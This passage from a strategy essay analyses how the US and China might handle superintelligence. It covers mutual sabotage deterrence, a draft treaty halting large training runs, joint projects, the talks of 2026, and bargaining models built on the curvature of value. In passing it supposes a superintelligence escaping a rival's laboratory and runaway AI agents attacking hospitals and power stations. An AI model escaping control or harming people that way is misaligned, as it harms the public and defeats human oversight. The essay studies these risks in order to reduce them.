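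Misjudging a rival's progress could be disastrous. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud computing service, American officials might attack because they mistook this for an attempt to build superintelligence. If they missed a real breakthrough, they might never get another chance to respond. Each government would also know that the other was weighing the same risks, so both would have a reason to strike early. The spying itself could raise tensions, because a spy who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it. American laboratories are also easier to penetrate than Chinese ones, although Chinese companies reveal a good deal by publishing their models.

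Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They expect the threat of sabotage to help by giving states a reason to accept inspections. The MIRI essay calls this circular, since a state would need inspections to make its threat credible and a credible threat to get the inspections. The reasoning is less circular than that, because ordinary espionage could make a threat partly credible at the start, which might be enough to win some access. But Hendrycks and Khoja concede a lot when they say that poor visibility makes any race dangerous, because it implies that governments would misread each other, and under MAIM they would act on those misreadings.

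States also need to know which actions would provoke sabotage. Hendrycks's clearest proposed red line is fully automated AI research, which he calls an "intelligence recursion". The MIRI essay objects that this line comes very late, leaving little time between a permitted activity and a decisive advantage. It also describes "salami slicing", in which a state approaches the line in steps so small that none seems to justify an attack. Drawing the line earlier doesn't solve the problem, because a model that gets better at ordinary programming also gets better at AI research, and developers often can't predict what their next model will be able to do.

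In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja point out that vague threats often work. American generals have hinted that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney adds that NATO has no exact rule for when it would shoot down a Russian aircraft, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew it could intrude safely. If talks fail to settle where the line is, a mild act of sabotage can show that somebody has crossed it.

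A vague red line works best when the forbidden act is unusual, such as taking down a power grid, because a cautious state can then keep well away from it. But using AI to write the code for better AI is now everyday work, and Rendall and colleagues say that the early stages of self-accelerating AI research are arguably visible already. To keep well away from a line against such research, a government would have to restrict its own companies' routine work. The MIRI essay therefore proposes red lines around the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, which outsiders can observe more easily. These lines would be clearer, but they would prevent much useful AI along with the dangerous kind, so governments would be slower to accept them.

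### Whether sabotage could stop a project

Critics disagree about speed, and their objections partly offset each other. Abecassis fears that an intelligence recursion could take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months or years. Mazarr expects a still slower process, in which superintelligence emerges through many small steps and arrives in some fields long before others. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also doubt that one country could get a decisive advantage, given that the United States and China are probably only months apart.

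MAIM therefore suits a middle range of speeds. If progress is too fast, rivals can't react in time, and if it is too slow, nobody gets far enough ahead to be worth sabotaging. Delaney thinks a transition lasting months to years would probably fall within that range. A race also looks most tempting in this range, which helps MAIM's case. Anyone who believes, as Aschenbrenner does, that a one-year lead could become permanent should expect a rival to believe it too, and to have time to respond.

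It is less clear whether sabotage could hit enough of a rival's AI industry. Mazarr, citing a commentary he wrote with two RAND colleagues, argues that neither country could strike hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Milder methods may only slow AI development. Abecassis describes tabletop exercises in which teams playing the American and Chinese governments regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides kept advancing, but more slowly, and he has not yet seen an exercise in which even unrestricted cyberattacks and physical strikes stopped them. He admits that the sample is small, and players' choices are weak evidence of what governments would do.

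A delay may be enough for some purposes. If both countries lose six months, neither gains on the other and both have six more months to work on safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count this in MAIM's favour, since racing speeds up both sides while deterrence slows both down. The case is much weaker if one country can protect itself and the other can't. They also warn that if both countries' AI projects become resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only missiles would be left to threaten them with, which they call dangerously unstable.

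### The risk of war

In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded to MAIM within about a week of its publication. They thought that the threat lacked credibility and might not deter anyone, but their gravest objection was that it could start a war. They argued that each side would watch the other with near paranoia because the moment of danger would be so hard to recognise, and they feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Rendall and colleagues add that even an unfounded fear of a disarming attack might make a government quick to fire in a crisis.

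The commentary also called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these words describe the bid for dominance, and that a state disrupting it is defending itself. They think the risk of escalation comes from superintelligence, whatever policy governments adopt. A country such as Russia, with a weak AI industry and a large nuclear arsenal, might prefer war to subjection if it had no milder way to stop its rivals. An agreed escalation ladder would give it one. If they are right, sabotage will happen whether or not states agree on rules for it.

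Much then depends on how likely the target is to back down. Delaney estimates this for the case in which the United States leads, and notes that the same logic applies if China does. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone built superintelligence. If China did expect that, he gives a 60% chance that its sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and if it did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM would work as described.

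The same figures imply about a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) of a worse outcome he doesn't calculate, in which China attacks effectively and the United States refuses to back down. For every three cases in which MAIM works, there would be two in which a nuclear power under attack keeps going. Not all of those would end in war, and the percentages are one researcher's guesses, but the risk is alarming if we trust the figures enough to be encouraged by the 25%.

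### When the prize is very large

Another objection, known as the "jackpot jinx", is that MAIM has no stable equilibrium, meaning that at least one side could always do better by changing course. Under MAD, a state that attacks is destroyed, so both sides do best by holding back. But superintelligence might bring almost unlimited benefits to whoever builds it. If the prize is infinite, any chance of winning it outweighs any finite punishment, so each state will try to build superintelligence and will attack the other to stop it from doing so.

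Assuming an infinite prize proves too much, because it implies that nuclear deterrence would fail as well. But a large finite prize can also weaken deterrence by sabotage. Let p be the chance that a project survives sabotage, V what the state would gain from success compared with holding back, and C what it would lose from failure. Trying is worthwhile when pV is greater than (1 − p)C. If one project in ten survives, the gain must be more than nine times the loss for the attempt to be worthwhile.

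That threat is a weaker deterrent than it looks. Rehman and colleagues observed that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it, because the project is gone either way. C is then little more than wasted money, so even a slim chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. To make failure hurt, rivals would have to threaten things other than the project. The MIRI essay predicts that MAIM will drift from denying a state its goal to punishing it for trying, and regards punishment as far more likely to escalate.

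Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods could steer it towards safer ones. And if it ignored every warning and refused all inspection, its rivals would at least know what it intended. These are real benefits, but they would only slow a race, not prevent one.

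The size of V depends on value curvature. If citizens have concave value, dominance adds little to a secure share, so a moderate threat should deter a government that serves them. For a ruler who cares most about supremacy, V may be enormous. V also grows with mistrust, because holding back is worth much less to a state that expects its rival to cheat.

### Resilience instead of threats

Some RAND researchers have proposed removing the threats. Under Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other closely, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and use better cybersecurity, stronger infrastructure and more work on controlling AI to make its society hard to damage. Frelinger and Mueller's similar AGI Rideout strategy would protect the American AI industry and develop defences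 against new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to slow AI progress.

These proposals reverse MAIM's advice on protection. Hendrycks and Khoja want AI projects to stay vulnerable, to deter anyone from trying for dominance. Mazarr wants them hidden, dispersed and defended, so that no one is tempted to attack. If AI brings power gradually and unevenly, as he expects, resilience is the better policy because starting a war would never be worthwhile. If a lead can suddenly become decisive, states would probably break a promise not to attack just when it mattered, and well-protected projects would be harder to stop by any means short of war.

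Loss of control is a stronger objection to resilience. A country can prepare for a rival's weapons, but it can't count on surviving a superintelligence that has escaped from the rival's laboratory. Mazarr's plan includes work on alignment but gives a country no way to stop another's reckless project, while MAIM at least offers a way to try.

### A stalemate that could lead to a settlement

A government that accepts MAIM has given up on dominance, so it is following a settlement strategy. But MAIM only creates a stalemate. It prevents either side from taking everything but leaves open what each will get, who may build superintelligence later, and under what rules. Both governments would still want to pursue dominance if they could do it unnoticed. A state might even use sabotage to win, by holding back a stronger rival while its own laboratories caught up. Delaney thinks this would probably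 provoke the United States to escalate, and that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably agree to limits of its own in return for an American slowdown.

Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation". Wary rivals are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect cheating and stop it, and the ability to sabotage lets them stop it. A leading state that expects to win also has little reason to share, but if it expects sabotage, it gives up less by sharing because it probably couldn't have won anyway.

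Whether the leader should welcome a standoff depends on the risk of war, the extra time it gives to solve alignment, and how much the leader values a shared future. Delaney calculates the value of a successful standoff as the chance of solving alignment with the extra time, multiplied by the value of a shared future. The value of an American race is the chance without that time, multiplied by the value of a future that America dominates. If the extra time raises the chance from 50% to 80%, and Americans would value a shared future at 70% of one they dominated, the standoff is worth 0.56 and the race 0.50. A 10% risk of a war that left nothing of value would lower the standoff's value to about 0.50, erasing its advantage.

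China is behind, so its alternative to the shared future is one that America dominates, which it presumably values much less. It therefore has more to gain from MAIM than the United States does, though this would reverse if China took the lead. Both countries have reason to use the stalemate while it lasts, because it depends on security weaknesses that companies already want to fix to keep out thieves.

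## The case for negotiated limits and shared control

Mutual sabotage can at best produce a stalemate, and negotiators would have to agree on what comes after it. The best reason to let them try is that slowing down alone gives safety research little time. Amodei wants American companies to slow by no more than their lead over China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a purely American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement could give safety research much longer, because China would stop too.

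Scher and his co-authors at MIRI think a halt by the United States and China alone would last perhaps a couple of years, until a company somewhere else reached the same point. The two countries could start a settlement, but they would eventually need nearly everyone else to join.

### A halt run by two governments

The MIRI proposal, published in November 2025, is a full draft treaty. It would stop progress towards superintelligence until researchers knew how to build it safely, which might take decades. The proposal argues that developers are not on track to solve alignment in time, but its case doesn't require readers to share this pessimism. Many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%, and governments already impose strict rules against far smaller and less likely disasters, for example in the nuclear industry.

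An Executive Council would hold power. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, which could admit other states with influence over AI development. Countries that joined the coalition would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries that refused could face sanctions, visa bans and a cut-off of chips, and as a last resort the coalition would disrupt their superintelligence projects. The two powers would therefore keep the threat of sabotage but direct it at outsiders instead of each other.

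The central rule limits how much computation a developer may use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need approval and monitoring, and below 10²² anyone could train freely. The maximum would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and a limit set too high could be disastrous.

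A limit on computation weakens over time, because better algorithms get more ability out of the same number of operations. The draft would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or would make cheating harder to detect. People could keep using existing AI.

The authors acknowledge that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", gives up some of the good that more advanced AI could do, hurts industry and financial markets, and may expose secrets to inspectors. They also see some danger that it would help authoritarians, though less than the present course does. China would give up its chance to overtake the United States and would have to let foreigners check how it uses its chips.

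If companies may keep running their existing models, an American company with a better model keeps it, and a Chinese company may not train its equal. The gap between existing models would stay as it was on the day of signing unless negotiators dealt with it separately. The United States would therefore lose the chance to widen its lead rather than the lead itself, though that loss matters a great deal to anyone who thinks that leads in AI compound. China might complain that the same rule had left it behind for decades.

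Whether the halt is justified depends mainly on how likely disaster is without it. Someone who puts the danger at 1% and expects AI to cure major diseases soon will think a delay of decades does great harm. Scher and colleagues thought their draft agreement would be sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that further AI progress could undermine it. Cheating has since become easier to hide, because existing models now do much of the work of AI research and fewer people would have to keep the secret. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will doesn't exist yet, and they suggest building up to the full agreement in stages.

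### One project, and who would govern it

An international project would let development continue, but in one place and under several governments. Forethought's researchers explored this idea in a series published in January 2026, which also covered world government and a global convention. One precedent they have studied is Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of commercial communications satellites in the 1960s. Its members voted in proportion to their investment, and the United States began with more than half of the votes. The American share later fell below half as other countries invested more.

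The United States would give up less by building AGI through a project on this pattern than by halting development. It would have to share the technology and accept that its partners could eventually outvote it, but it would start in charge. Its partners would give up the option of building AGI themselves in return for a minority of the votes and a share of the benefits.

If the United States and its allies kept China out, the project would be Amodei's entente with a charter, and Beijing would have at least as much reason to fear it as to fear an American company. If China were a member, it would gain votes and access but lose its independent programme, while Washington would have to let its main rival help govern the most powerful system in the world. Only a project that included China would be a settlement between the two countries, and it would be much harder to win support for in either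 capital.

The series argues that if AGI sets off very fast progress, the first project to build it could become a world government in practice, even if nobody wanted one. If that project were a research consortium, the voting rules diplomats had chosen for it would work as a constitution for everyone, including countries that never joined. Administrative questions, such as who can dismiss the director and who may inspect the instructions given to the models, would become some of the most important in politics. A joint project would also have no competitor to restrain it, so Washington and Beijing might share power fairly with each other and still treat the rest of the world badly.

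A global convention would put off these decisions until governments knew more. They would agree in advance on a sign that an intelligence explosion, a very rapid burst of AI progress driven by automated AI research, was beginning. When the sign appeared, they would meet to write the necessary treaties. Governments give up little by promising this today, so it is the easiest of these designs to agree on. But by the time they met, one country might be ahead, and it would have the most to lose by waiting. Negotiations are also slow. If automated research fits a decade of progress into a year, two and a half years' worth would happen during three months of talks, so the plan needs a pause in AI development while the convention meets.

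### Offering China something better than second place

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China: Trade Throttling for Pacing* (2026), philosopher Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development, and should use that threat to bargain for a deal that slows both countries.

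Naval history gives some support to their premise. In 1922 Japan agreed to keep a battle fleet three-fifths the size of the American or British fleet. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio as a mark of inferiority, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. A Chinese government that signed away any chance of catching up in AI could expect similar anger at home.

The plan needs both the threat and the offer. If China expects to catch up anyway, it has little reason to slow down unless the threat makes refusing worse. But the threat alone would only give China a reason to build its own chips faster, so the offer has to make accepting more attractive. Each government would keep its own AI programme, but the United States would give up its hope of a permanent lead and China would give up the chance to overtake it.

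Amodei, by contrast, wants to keep the restrictions on chips during a slowdown, because they create the lead that makes slowing safe. Goldstein and Salib would use throttling as a bargaining threat, which works only if the other side believes the throttling will stop once it complies. Beijing may doubt that, since American controls on chips have been in place since 2022. A government that has already restricted most of what it can also has less left to threaten, and a greater need to show that it would lift the restrictions.

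It is also hard to know how much throttling would hurt. After the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Bessent said that Chinese companies were placing few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they could buy under licence, because they were trying to develop their own. He thought they were probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, Washington has years to use this leverage. If Chinese chipmakers improve faster than he expects, Washington should bargain soon.

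### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The diplomacy of 2026 was much more modest than any of these designs. In May, Trump and Xi asked their officials to set up a channel for talks on AI. In September, Bessent met Chinese officials to prepare for Xi's state visit. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed a system of alerts for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

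The two presidents met at the White House on 24 September. Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, and Trump resisted new curbs because he wanted to preserve American leadership. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), a list of results from China's official news agency, Xinhua, places their agreement on AI seventh. The two countries would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

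The governments disagreed even about what to call the technology. The White House announced that both leaders would use "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI in general, but the Chinese list calls it AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating, although the summit had produced no major breakthrough.

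The incident channel could be valuable in a crisis like the one that alarmed Amodei. If a swarm of runaway AI agents broke into Chinese hospitals or power stations, Beijing would want to know within hours whether this was an accident or an American attack. But according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what counted as an incident or what should happen after a warning. Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. A warning also helps only if the other side believes it, and a state that had launched an attack might call it an accident.

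On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also said they should have "no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the dialogue had not mentioned testing. Six days after the speech, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

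Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure it always stays under human control. The two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". At the summit, Trump repeated that he opposed global rules for AI.

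Bessent described the most concrete result the next day. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. He said the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories still needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The Chinese account of the meeting doesn't mention a military agreement. Xi's remark about human control is consistent with one, but it is hard to hold China to a promise that only the United States has described. The agreement would extend a November 2024 statement in which Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

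By the end of November the two governments had agreed to talk, to warn each other of accidents and, by Washington's account, to keep humans in charge of major military operations. Neither Bessent's account nor the Chinese one mentions slowing AI development, limiting the size of training runs or letting inspectors into data centres. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two governments expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

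### What Beijing says it wants

China set out its official position on governing AI in October 2023, in its Global AI Governance Initiative. The document calls for AI to remain under human control, in nearly the same words Xi used in Shenzhen, and supports an international body under the United Nations. It also opposes exclusive blocs and the use of technological monopolies to hold other countries back. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai. Xi has also called for a governance framework with Global South countries and presents China as a pioneer of open-source AI.

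These proposals would give China a say in the rules and protect its access to the technology, and they don't limit how capable AI may become. China wants global institutions, which Trump rejects, but neither government has offered to stop building more capable AI. Chinese concern about safety may still be sincere. The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence service, recently called for the country to speed up work on a system for managing AI security risks.

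China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded to Amodei's September essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and saying that all parties should work together on AI, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026). The commerce ministry was harsher and saw the essay as more evidence that the United States wants "technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan, who cites the state-run *Global Times*. Xiang Ligang, a researcher the newspaper interviewed, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation on pacing while openly trying to widen the American lead.

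Stan mocks the ministry for treating a chief executive's blog post as White House policy. The criticism is partly fair, since Trump had dismissed the post too. But Amodei had asked Washington to restrict China's remote access to chips, and two months later the Commerce Department did so. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the part of the plan aimed at China was becoming policy faster than the part that would slow American companies.

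China's official complaints about chip controls are also bargaining positions. China would gain from looser controls whether or not it cared about safety, so we can learn little from its complaints about what it would give in return. The United States could learn much more by making a serious offer to slow AI development in both countries and relax the controls in stages, but it hasn't made one.

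### Whether talks only help the side that is behind

Americans who distrust negotiation often say that the leading country gains nothing from it. In their view, the country that is behind keeps working, gets the restrictions relaxed and learns the leader's methods, while the leader wastes its advantage.

How far this is true depends on what the two sides agree to. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead. If it pauses alone for eight months, China catches up, but if both pause, it keeps its lead. If both work at half speed, China needs sixteen months to reach today's American level, and by then the United States will have advanced by the same amount. Equal slowing therefore protects the leader, which is why Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse it if it is permanent.

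A fixed ceiling on capabilities, by contrast, lets the follower catch up. Suppose the ceiling is a year of normal progress above the best American model. The United States reaches it in a year and waits, and China catches up eight months later. Critics of negotiation are right that the leader accepts eventual parity in this kind of deal. The deal might still be worth accepting if the race would probably end in disaster, or if the lead was likely to disappear anyway. If the lead is already shrinking, the leader will get better terms this year than next.

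The criticism does not fit what the governments did in 2026 well. The United States did not relax its chip controls in return for the dialogue, and it tightened them three days before the presidents met. The incident channel benefits the leader at least as much as the follower, because the strongest models are American and the worst accidents will probably happen first in American laboratories. If they do, Washington will badly need Beijing to believe that they were accidents. Exchanging test methods does help Chinese developers, but teaching them to test their models properly would protect Americans too. People all over the world download Chinese models, and Americans worry that most Chinese laboratories publish no safety evaluations.

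Cheating is a more serious worry. If China secretly kept working at full speed while the United States slowed, even an equal deal would become a unilateral pause, so the United States needs a way to detect violations before it gives up anything it can't get back. China has the same worry about American companies, which have more chips to cheat with. It can also reverse the original criticism and argue that talks help only the side that is ahead, by persuading everyone else to stop before they catch up. India made that complaint about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which it never signed, and tested a bomb in 1974.

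## How the curvature of value decides between a gamble and a share

To judge a deal, a government must compare it with what it expects from racing. That comparison depends partly on the curvature of value. A small model with illustrative numbers, not estimates, shows how much the curvature matters.

Suppose the United States wins the race with probability p and China wins with probability q. Otherwise there is a catastrophe, such as a loss of control over AI, that leaves nothing of value to anyone. Total victory is worth 1 to Americans and catastrophe is worth 0. In a settlement, catastrophe still happens with probability t. If it doesn't, the United States gets a share s of the future's resources and China gets the rest.

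Americans may also see some good in what China would do with its share. Let c be the value to Americans of Chinese-held resources, as a fraction of their value if Americans held them. If c is 0, a future run by China is no better for Americans than extinction, and if c is 1, they don't mind who is in charge. A settlement that gives Americans a share s is therefore worth as much to them as holding s + c(1 − s) of the future's resources.

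Curvature enters as an exponent, a, which turns those resources into value. When a is 1, value is linear, and when a is below 1, it is concave. On the square-root curve, where half the resources give 71% of the value, a is 0.5. The two strategies are then worth:

- Racing: p + q·c^a
- Settling: (1 − t)(s + c(1 − s))^a

Let p be 0.6 and q be 0.2, so a race ends in catastrophe one time in five. Let t be 0.05 and the split equal. If c is 0, racing is worth 0.60 on any curve, because it brings everything or nothing. Settling is worth 0.475 (0.95 × 0.5) if value is linear and 0.67 (0.95 × 0.71) on the square-root curve. So two American officials could agree about every fact of the race and still disagree about whether to race, because one thinks half the future is half as good as all of it and the other thinks it is about 71% as good.

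Raising c makes both strategies more valuable, especially settling. A settlement that avoids catastrophe always leaves half the resources in Chinese hands, whereas a race leaves them all there only one time in five, so any good that Americans see in Chinese control counts for more in a settlement. With these numbers and linear value, settling is better once c passes about 0.45. At 0.5, racing is worth 0.70 and settling 0.7125. Similarly, in an early model of an AI race, from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice*, more "enmity" between the teams can make a disaster more likely.

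### The smallest share worth accepting

The break-even share is the smallest share a state should accept rather than race. When c is 0, it is the s that solves (1 − t)s^a = p, so s = (p/(1 − t))^(1/a). For the United States this is 0.63 if value is linear (a = 1), 0.40 if a is 0.5 and 0.16 if a is 0.25. For China, the same formula applies with its own odds, q, in place of p.

A deal is possible when the two break-even shares add up to no more than 1, because each side can then get at least its break-even share.

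| Curve | United States (odds 0.6) | China (odds 0.2) | Sum | China if it puts its odds at 0.5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 (linear) | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 1.16 |
| a = 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| a = 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.002 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.24 |

Linear value therefore doesn't by itself require racing. The linear shares (0.63 and 0.21) leave 16% of the future unclaimed because a settlement avoids most of the risk of catastrophe. When both sides value the future linearly, their shares sum to (p + q)/(1 − t), so a deal is possible whenever a settlement is no more likely than a race to end in catastrophe.

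But the deal would have to be unequal. If the United States values the future linearly, it would need at least 63% of it, while China would accept as little as 21%. Both would prefer a 70–30 split to racing, but the United States would prefer racing to an equal split. Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse permanent second place. If they are right, China could reject an unequal deal out of pride even if it would gain from it. If both countries have square-root curves, any US share from 40% to 96% would work, including an equal split. Concave value is most useful here because it allows a deal that neither side finds humiliating.

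The reasoning comes from the study of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when fighting is costly and they could agree on the likely result beforehand. In his example, two states are dividing $100, and either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 on average to each state, so both should prefer any split between $31 and $69. Fearon calls these splits the bargaining range.

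In an AI race, the extra danger of catastrophe corresponds to the $20. Fearon also notes that risk-averse states, which prefer a sure half to an even chance of everything, have a bargaining range even if war costs nothing. The same is true in an AI race. If a settlement were just as dangerous as a race, with t at 0.2, the linear break-even shares would add up to 1 and leave nothing to gain, while the square-root shares would add up to 0.63 and leave 0.37 to bargain over.

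### When both sides expect to win

China may rate its chances higher than Americans do. If it puts its odds at 50% while the United States still puts its own at 60%, the break-even shares with linear value are 0.53 for China and 0.63 for the United States. These add up to more than the whole, so no deal is possible. The two governments can't both be right, since their odds add up to 110%, but each will act on its own estimate. With square-root curves, the shares fall to 0.28 and 0.40, which leaves plenty of room for a deal. The highest odds China could give itself before a deal became impossible are 35% if value is linear for both sides and nearly 74% if both have square-root curves.

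In Fearon's example, optimism can rule out a bargain. If each state is certain of victory, war seems worth $80 to both, and no division of the $100 can give both that much. He argues that rational governments with the same information should reach the same odds, so a lasting disagreement must come from secrets. Each could reveal what it knows, but each can also get better terms by exaggerating its strength, so the other has reason to doubt what it says. AI makes this harder, because a laboratory that proved its strength by revealing a new algorithm would also give its rival the algorithm.

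*Partial Information and the Puzzle of War*, a set of university lecture notes, calculates how secrecy affects the chance of war in a version of Fearon's model with linear value. One state seizes something, and the other must decide whether to fight. If only the second state's costs of war are secret, war breaks out about 21% of the time on average. If each side's estimate of its own strength is also secret, the figure rises to 34%. These averages assume that every combination of strength and cost is equally likely, which is not true of real governments, so the increase is more informative than either number.

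*Information Hazards in AI Races* describes how a competitor that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety, making catastrophe more likely. The added danger should make a settlement more attractive to both sides, but a government that doesn't notice it won't take it into account. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions that make a race look worthwhile also make it extremely dangerous. On that view, nobody who values the prize very highly should also put p + q close to 1.

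### The curves hidden in other models

Most published models of the race assume something about curvature, though they rarely mention it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study agreements that special processors on AI chips would verify or enforce. They set the value of a working agreement at 1 and estimate the value of winning relative to it. If states value territory and resources linearly, the estimate is between 2 and 10, depending on the share a state expects under the agreement. It is near 1 if states care little about gaining more than they already have, and Aarne and Petrie choose 1.5.

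Aarne and Petrie assume that winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement. If the agreement gives each side half the future, that half is worth two-thirds of the whole, which corresponds to an a of about 0.58. Assuming a 10% risk of catastrophe in a race, they find that a state should keep the agreement unless breaking it first would give it at least a 74% chance of winning. If winning were worth twice as much as the agreement, as it would be for a linear state with a half share, a 56% chance would be enough to justify cheating. For a linear state that expected only a tenth of the future, 11% would be enough. Aarne and Petrie call 1.5 a reasonable balance between the two extremes, but they offer no evidence about what any government wants.

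They also treat losing the race as no better than catastrophe, though they admit that a state would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. They say that correcting this could make cheating more tempting, but raising c in the model above had the opposite effect. The effect depends on why losing is bearable. If Americans think that a Chinese future would contain much that is good, they should also value the Chinese half of a settlement more. If they would merely be glad to survive, only the race looks better, since they would survive under a settlement anyway.

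An August 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, relies on a much stronger assumption, that catastrophe is at least nine times as bad as winning is good, and calls it conservative. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The essay shows that this holds only while the risk of catastrophe is below W/(W + D), where W is how much better winning is than the status quo and D is how much worse catastrophe is. Above that threshold, each side does better by pausing if the other pauses too. The essay's assumption puts the threshold at most at 10%.

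But a ratio of nine to one means that the present world, in which neither country rules, already has 90% of the value of total victory. If we count that world as a half share, a is about 0.15, which makes the curve far more concave than Aarne and Petrie's. For someone with linear value, catastrophe would be only as bad as winning was good, and the threshold would be 50%. A reader made a similar objection in the comments, noting that the winner could use the resources of the whole reachable universe for its own values. The essay's conclusion may well be right for most governments, but only if they share its view that there is little to gain from winning.

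Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, vary how bad a catastrophe would be and ask when a pause serves a state's own interest. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − W, where W here is the winner's advantage, so a low W has much the same effect as a high c. Suppose two evenly matched states are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence, and the winner takes everything. The model's formulas then imply that each should pause, if the other does, once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If the loser gets 30% of the prize, that threshold falls to 0.8. For a state to pause while the other races, the threshold is almost nine if the winner takes everything and about six if the loser gets 30%.

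Curvature plays no part in these results because the pause in the model makes the contest safer but doesn't divide the prize, which one side still wins. Guaranteeing both states a share would make a pause more attractive to any state with concave value, so the model may understate how often a negotiated pause is possible.

Other models assume linear value outright. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the first to deploy AGI has an expected payoff of V, the system's monetary value, times π, the probability that it is aligned, minus the expected cost of catastrophe and the cost of the investment. The follower gets almost none of the market. For any fixed cost of catastrophe, a large enough V makes deployment profitable, however small π is. That may describe a company that maximises expected profit, but a state whose citizens can gain only so much would never accept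 such a gamble just because the prize had grown.

### Which interests and moral views have which curve

Governments mention security and prosperity more than any other interests, and the value of both is concave for most citizens. A country that nobody can invade gains little from being twice as hard to invade. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* suggests a logarithmic curve for very large quantities of resources. On this curve every doubling is worth the same, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 is as good as going from $100 million to $200 million. A country that started with one star system would have to double its resources about 73 times to have all 10²² reachable stars. If it settled for half of them, it would miss only the last doubling and still get almost 99% of the possible gain, even though a logarithmic curve has no ceiling.

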